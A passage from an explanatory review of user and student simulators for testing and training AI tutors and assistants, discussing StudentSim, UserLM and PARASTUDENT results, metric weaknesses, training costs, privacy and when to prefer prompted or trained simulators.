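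GPT-4.1 then judged whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the next attempt and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. The researchers used the simulator's results to predict which series of attempts came from students who had used the feedback more than the median. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-use series gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-use one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For correct use of feedback, the best trained simulator reached about 0.80, while prompted models scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

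This is a promising way to find weak feedback before students see it. But the test compares different students and problems, not two comments to the same student. A student who ignored the first four comments will probably ignore the fifth, however good it is, and the simulator can partly infer this from the earlier attempts. Including the feedback also made the predicted pass rates barely more accurate, with one trained model's average error falling from 28.3 to 27.8 percentage points. The simulator may have learned more about how students revise code than about what makes a comment useful.

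### One simulator per student

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 people. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so the team first trained one model each for chess, English and maths on many students' records, then adjusted a copy for each person. The chess records came from online games, the English records from learners' essays, and the maths records from answers to exercises.

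The table gives two scores from 0 to 1. Fidelity measures how well the simulator reproduces what the student did, such as the chess move played or the answer chosen. Correction measures how often the simulator gives the right answer after a tutor explains a mistake.

| | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated students | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Training records per student | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
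| Fidelity, StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Correction, StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |
| Correction, GPT-5.4 | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |

In chess, where there are the most records, the gain in fidelity is large. In maths it is less than three points.

The correction score has a more serious weakness, because it compares the simulator's answer with the right answer, not with what the real student did next. A simulated student that obeyed every tutor would score 1. Yang and colleagues want a student that can follow guidance, since one that never changes its answer can't help train a tutor. But a simulated maths student that corrects itself 92% of the time may be so easy to teach that it makes poor tutors look good. For chess and maths, a language model also wrote the guidance, so there is no record of real students responding to it.

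As a trial, the researchers used the simulator shared by all chess players to train a chess tutor. The tutor earned a reward when its advice led the simulated player to a better move. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors without knowing which was which.

| How the tutor was trained | Responses without a misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
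| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

StudentSim's large leads in accuracy and personalisation may not come from the simulated student. Its reward also included a penalty for describing the board wrongly and a bonus for teaching through questions, and the GPT-5.4 reward had neither. The raters judged personalisation for a student who liked being taught through questions. Guidance is the fairest comparison, and StudentSim leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.23 points there. Adding the same penalty and bonus to the GPT-5.4 reward would show how much the simulator contributed.

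### What training costs

The amount of training data needed depends on how broad the simulator has to be. UserLM needed hundreds of thousands of conversations to imitate chatbot users in general, while PARASTUDENT needed only a few thousand submissions from one course. Computing time varies in the same way. Training UserLM 8B took 227 hours on four graphics processors, whereas training the shared StudentSim models took between 25 and 75 minutes on eight.

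In education, privacy is a bigger obstacle to training a simulator than computing power is. Polygence told participants at the start of each call that it was recording, let them opt out, and removed identifying details before training. Even so, a model that can imitate a particular student on request has stored something about that student. A school that wants to train a simulator on its pupils' conversations should ask permission for that specific use and be cautious about sharing the model.

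Trained simulators also follow instructions less reliably. UserLM, for example, adds demands of its own, and its successor still struggled when it had many facts to convey. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that a simulator trained on WildChat would have trouble with the long instructions used in customer-service tests. Naous and colleagues say UserLM is also more likely than an ordinary assistant to produce toxic text, because its base model probably had no safety training.

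A trained simulator learns only from the people in its data. Polygence's students chose months of individual mentoring, and Berkeley's programmers are not typical beginners. The data is also limited by the assistants those people used. WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a conversation with a new assistant may develop in ways the data doesn't cover, leaving the simulator with no examples to imitate. One remedy is to start from part of a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns. Another is to collect new conversations from time to time and retrain the simulator.

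### Choosing between prompting and training

| Purpose | Where to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a new tutor prompt hasn't made things much worse | Prompted simulator with profiles | It is cheap and can detect large differences |
| Testing rare situations, such as a student who panics | Prompted simulator | Few real conversations contain them |
| Testing how an assistant handles vague requests | Trained simulator, with a check that it reveals the necessary facts | Prompted users explain too much |
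| Training a writing assistant | Trained simulator | People preferred the resulting assistant |
| Predicting how students in a course will use feedback | Simulator trained on that course's records | Prompted models did little better than guessing |

The choice is less clear for training tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues got useful results from an ordinary Llama student, and the chess trial doesn't show how much a trained student adds. Until someone compares trained and prompted students with the same reward and real learners, a prompted student with a separate penalty for giving away answers is a reasonable start.

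A team that can't train a simulator can still begin each conversation with a real user's opening message. If it then uses the simulator to train an assistant, it should test that assistant with a different simulator, and with a small group of people before release.
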